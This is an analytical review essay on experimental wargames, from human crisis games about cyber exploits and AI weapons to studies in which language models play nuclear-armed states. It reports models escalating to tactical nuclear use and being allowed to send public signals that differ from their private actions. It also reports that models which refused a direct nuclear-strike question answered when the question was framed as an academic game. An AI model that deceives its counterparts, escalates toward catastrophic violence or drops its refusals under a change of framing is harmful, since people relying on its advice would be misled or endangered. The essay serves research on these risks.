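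The point about technology is compatible with the Berkeley argument, because random assignment and control games would work just as well on paper. Computers mainly make them cheaper. A game can also be called analytical without being rigorous. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most of the self-described analytical wargames they have reviewed didn't have adequate tests for statistical significance or enough control games. They support the experimental approach and work at Livermore, one of the laboratories that helped build SIGNAL.

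### Positions in between

A wargame can be more or less experimental, depending on how much control its designers give up for realism. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie and colleagues compare three games about cyber conflict. In the International Crisis War Game, experts play a national security cabinet, and the designers vary the scenario they face. The game has no live opponent, and what players do in one round doesn't change the next. A game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano also has no live opponent. Its more than 250 participants, who ranged from students to military officers, received one of four briefing packets. In Island Intercept, players represent the United States and China in a conflict that starts over Taiwan, and an umpire settles their moves with dice.

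Experts took part in the International Crisis War Game, which was a controlled experiment, so the objection to lay players applies to SIGNAL's sample rather than to the experimental method. Experts are harder to recruit, though, so requiring them usually means running fewer games.

Reddie and colleagues describe a "trilemma" between analytical utility, contextual realism and player engagement. Realism can conflict with engagement as well as with analysis. A player who leads a country in wartime would soon lose interest if she also had to choose rations, uniforms and camp layouts for thousands of troops. Engagement can conflict with analysis too, because more options make the game more interesting but spread players' choices across more possibilities, so researchers need more games to find a pattern. The right balance also depends on who plays, since hobbyists may enjoy complicated rules that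 would put off a policymaker.

The trilemma is a useful checklist, but the three aims don't always conflict. A good map can make a game both more realistic and more engaging. Reddie and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies. They place analytical wargames near the middle and suggest that these might be a "Goldilocks method". But a game's position in the middle doesn't show whether it balances the aims well or is both too artificial for us to learn about real crises and too complicated to isolate a cause.

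In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021), Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider give political scientists more practical guidance on choosing a design, players, rules, scenario and data. They recommend basing each trade-off on the research question. They see ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in real life, as the main advantage of wargames. Like the Berkeley group, they expect wargames to do better than surveys on this. They also expect elite players to resemble real decision-makers more closely than typical survey respondents do, so their view on who should play is closer to that of Oberholtzer and colleagues.

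Tecott admires the guide but points out that a wargame can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough, because no game can reproduce the stress of a decision that could destroy cities. She also thinks the guide is too cautious about prediction. It recommends using wargames to explain why something happened rather than to predict what will happen, but a researcher who has found the cause of a behavior should be better at predicting it. Repeated experimental games could at least change our estimate of how likely an effect is.

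Tecott adds that a finding may depend on the "road to war" the organizers wrote. This is a problem for experimental games as well as seminar games, because repeating one scenario makes the result more precise without showing that it holds in others. All 425 SIGNAL games gave players the same three goals in the same basic situation, so they can't show whether tailored weapons would matter more in a different crisis.

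## Experimental games about crises and AI

SIGNAL tested one invented crisis, mostly with paid participants. Other researchers have run experimental wargames with officials and officers on drones, cyber attacks and AI weapons, and some recent games have had no human players. Most of this work developed alongside the Berkeley project. The political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg and Jacquelyn Schneider were running experimental games in 2017 and 2018, before the Berkeley group's article appeared in *Science* in December 2018. Schneider's later papers cite that article as one source among several.

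### Crisis games with experienced players

*Wargame of Drones* (2022), by Lin-Greenberg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes games in which national security professionals worked through a crisis after an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less. A survey experiment supported this finding, whereas SIGNAL's survey and game produced conflicting results.

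Schneider's International Crisis Wargame was one of the first large series of experimental games. Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people in 115 teams played it at military colleges, universities and Sandia, and finally online. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* to study cyber attacks on nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order a launch. More than half of the players were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and the rest included students. Only 16% of all players described themselves as nuclear experts.

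Four to six players form the cabinet of an invented state whose nuclear-armed neighbor has seized a region inside its borders. Chance decides whether the team has a cyber exploit, a cyber vulnerability, both, or neither. An exploit lets the team hack the neighbor's command system and block a nuclear launch, and a vulnerability gives the neighbor the same power over the team's weapons. The team writes a response plan and selects from a list of sixteen actions. In a second scenario, the neighbor invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Because the game has no opponent or white cell, the researchers can compare all the teams directly.

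| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% of 27 teams | 21% of 24 teams |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% of 30 | 11% of 26 |
| Vulnerability only | 28% of 30 | 0% of 23 |
| Neither | 28% of 28 | 0% of 24 |

Many scholars had expected the danger to come from the vulnerability, because a state that fears losing control of its weapons might use them early. No team in the first scenario launched a nuclear attack. Based on the percentages, about eight of the 50 teams with the exploit in the second scenario did, and none of the 47 without it. If the exploit made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is about 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so chance could explain it.

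The written plans help explain the attacks. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that wrote about disabling the neighbor's nuclear forces planned to use the exploit, often together with air strikes or special forces. Players trusted the exploit even though the briefing described it in the same uncertain terms as the vulnerability. Many teams with the vulnerability said it had made them more cautious, but some planned to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or to automate the launch, which would make an accidental war more likely.

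More than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their second plan anyway. Schneider and colleagues treat this as a sign of overconfidence in cyber weapons, but the form may have encouraged it by listing a cyber attack on nuclear command as an option for every team. Either way, part of the control group planned as if it had the exploit, which makes the comparison with the treatment group less clean. The researchers also made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be, so the game tests an extreme case. And because the game had no opponent, it can't show whether an aggressive plan would have led to war.

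Only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, whereas players used them in 73% of SIGNAL's games. The teams earned no points for destroying territory, made only one decision per scenario, and had to agree among themselves. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal.

### AI as the treatment

Schneider also worked on a game in which the researchers varied the quality of an AI weapon. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

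In the first move, the team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon's accuracy and its crew's training were each randomly set to high or low. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team planned what to do next. Whether China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo was also randomly assigned.

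China's posture affected what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. It would be a mistake to conclude that officials don't care how well an AI weapon works. If half of the teams received each version, the comparison was between 24 teams and 24 others. For an action that about half of all teams choose, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 24) = 0.14

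The 95% interval therefore extends about 28 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If better accuracy had changed the decision of one team in five, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

This game concerned an AI weapon, while Goldblum and Reddie's example concerned AI that advises leaders. The European Leadership Network argues for experimental wargames on AI advice in nuclear crises, partly because the systems are classified and many don't exist yet. A game can use a mock-up instead. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, has also run games as an experiment on AI and nuclear crises. The players in its *Algorithmic Stability* had at least ten years of national security experience.

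### Language models as players

SIGNAL also had an interface through which a program could play, and the Berkeley team hoped to train models on the choices people made. Researchers have since found that they can create artificial players more easily by giving a general-purpose language model a briefing and asking it what it would do.

Lamparth and colleagues note that early US military attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play but also to more nuclear use. The first language-model studies raised similar concerns. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, and all five escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

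To compare models directly with people, Lamparth and colleagues gave the US-China game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. A single model wrote the discussion among six imaginary players and then chose the team's actions. They ran each configuration 80 times.

The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 matched on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled people less. These counts overstate the similarity, because a match only means that a statistical test found no difference, and with 48 human teams the test would miss many real differences. All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire until fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

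The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, although protecting American lives ranked higher.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did reproduce the pattern of treatment effects, responding to China's posture but not to accuracy or training. This lends some support to Sandia's argument that the choice of players matters less when researchers compare two versions of a game. But only one of the three factors had a measurable effect on people, so the models had little to reproduce.

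### Where the escalation comes from

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

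Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each option but no number showing how escalatory it was. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told the change was accidental.

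According to Panda and Reddie's figures, models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened to use strategic ones in 76%. Payne's summary of the study for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), adds that models launched a full strategic attack only once by choice and a couple of times by accident. When one side used tactical weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

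Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as passive in open-ended games but ready to launch a sudden nuclear attack as a deadline approached. The win rates imply that GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against other models and eight with deadlines. The scenarios also differed in what was at stake, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

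Payne's study has no human control group, so the 95% figure can't show that the models are more aggressive than people. Rates of nuclear use in human games vary so widely that people playing the same game might also have used tactical weapons nearly every time.

League and Dawson found much less escalation when they designed their own game, in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. They ran three versions a few times each. In the first, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, a change similar to the one SIGNAL tested, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

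They suggest that escalation may come from the objectives set in a game rather than from the models' dispositions. Panda and Reddie had blamed the training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written about backing down or accepting defeat. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to win might lead a model to draw on that literature.

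League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs can't settle the matter. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players had no assigned goals at first, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. An experiment could separate the effects of these differences by running the same models through all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu. Repeating it with several models would show whether disposition also matters.

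The way a game ends may also affect the results, because a model that predicts every game will have a loser has less reason to settle. All of Payne's games produced a winner, 86% of them by knockout. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes AI simulations in which decisive victories were rare and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining.

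### What more games can and can't measure

Researchers can run thousands of language-model games and change only one sentence in the briefing, so in this respect the games suit the Berkeley group's method well.

But if researchers want to learn about people, running more games only measures the models more precisely. The RAND critics raised the same objection to using volunteers in place of officials, and it applies more strongly to models because they aren't human.

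Researchers have to give models and people the same game to estimate how far the two differ. The precision of that comparison depends mostly on the smaller human sample. With 48 human teams, the margin of error in the US-China game would still be about 28 points even if the models played a million times. Payne argues that simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Calibrating them for a small effect would require large human datasets, which the models were supposed to make unnecessary.

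The games avoid this problem when they are used to study the language models themselves. A government that plans to take advice from a language model needs to know how that model behaves in a crisis, and repeated games can measure this directly. Panda and Reddie likewise write that such games provide data on language models and not on the human behavior behind conflict.

Even then, the result applies to a particular model with a particular prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment on nine models in which only the language of the prompt varied. Each model made a single decision as the leader of a state that could destroy its rival without risk of retaliation. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move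 in an academic game. A model's behavior in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do as an adviser, where it might refuse or treat the consequences as real.

### Whether the games should inform policy

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe for that use, supported by evidence outsiders can check. The concern is greatest in open-ended games, where a model may both play a state and adjudicate, so that its text determines both what the state attempts and what happens as a result.

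Matlin lists five ways such games can fail. The rulings can be opaque, and they can push a crisis toward war. A model can drift from its assigned role or miss moves a real adversary might try. A game can also serve as "decision laundering" by making a decision that lacks a sound basis look as if it rests on analysis. Seminar games have some of these problems too, as Tecott's criticism of white cells shows. The problems are harder to notice when the same AI system produces both the moves and the rulings, because it may treat its own biased output as plausible.

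Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play professional wargames as experts do. She thinks the grudges, loyalties and imperfect memories that people bring to a game help it resemble a real conflict. Designers can imitate some of this. Payne's models gave less weight to older events but still remembered major betrayals. Whether people forget in the same way is an empirical question, and Cohen is right that nobody should assume the answer. But her prediction that models will never play as experts do goes further than the evidence, which covers only a few models and games.

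One argument for using the models is cost. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that cheaper games would let more people take part, including academics and ordinary citizens, and so bring a wider range of ideas into foreign policy. League and Dawson add that governments will probably use AI to inform security decisions anyway, so wargames should include it to test how those decisions hold up under stress. Matlin also supports stress tests of AI systems that influence decisions, but does not accept that passing one makes a system safe to use.

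The RUSI article offers a more ambitious defense, reporting that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis supported a conclusion from the AI simulations: nuclear use is most plausible when the stakes are critical but not existential. Checking the simulations against human games is the right approach, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if other people had designed the exercises, since one analyst's assumptions could shape both the exercises and the simulations.

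Panda and Reddie would mostly have people, rather than the models, play the games and make the decisions under study. They suggest using the models to write scenarios, prepare answers to questions players might ask, look for inconsistencies before a game starts and search hundreds of pages of notes afterwards. During a game, a model could help players think through an adversary's likely responses or help the white cell judge an unusual move.

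An AI opponent for human players is a compromise between these positions. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, tested whether one could behave realistically and coherently as a crisis developed in a wargame about NATO in the Arctic. A good AI opponent would give the International Crisis Wargame the live adversary it lacks, and SIGNAL's organizers would not have needed to find three people at once. Researchers would have to check that the AI behaved the same way in the treatment and control games, apart from its responses to the players. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in the opponent for a change in human behavior.
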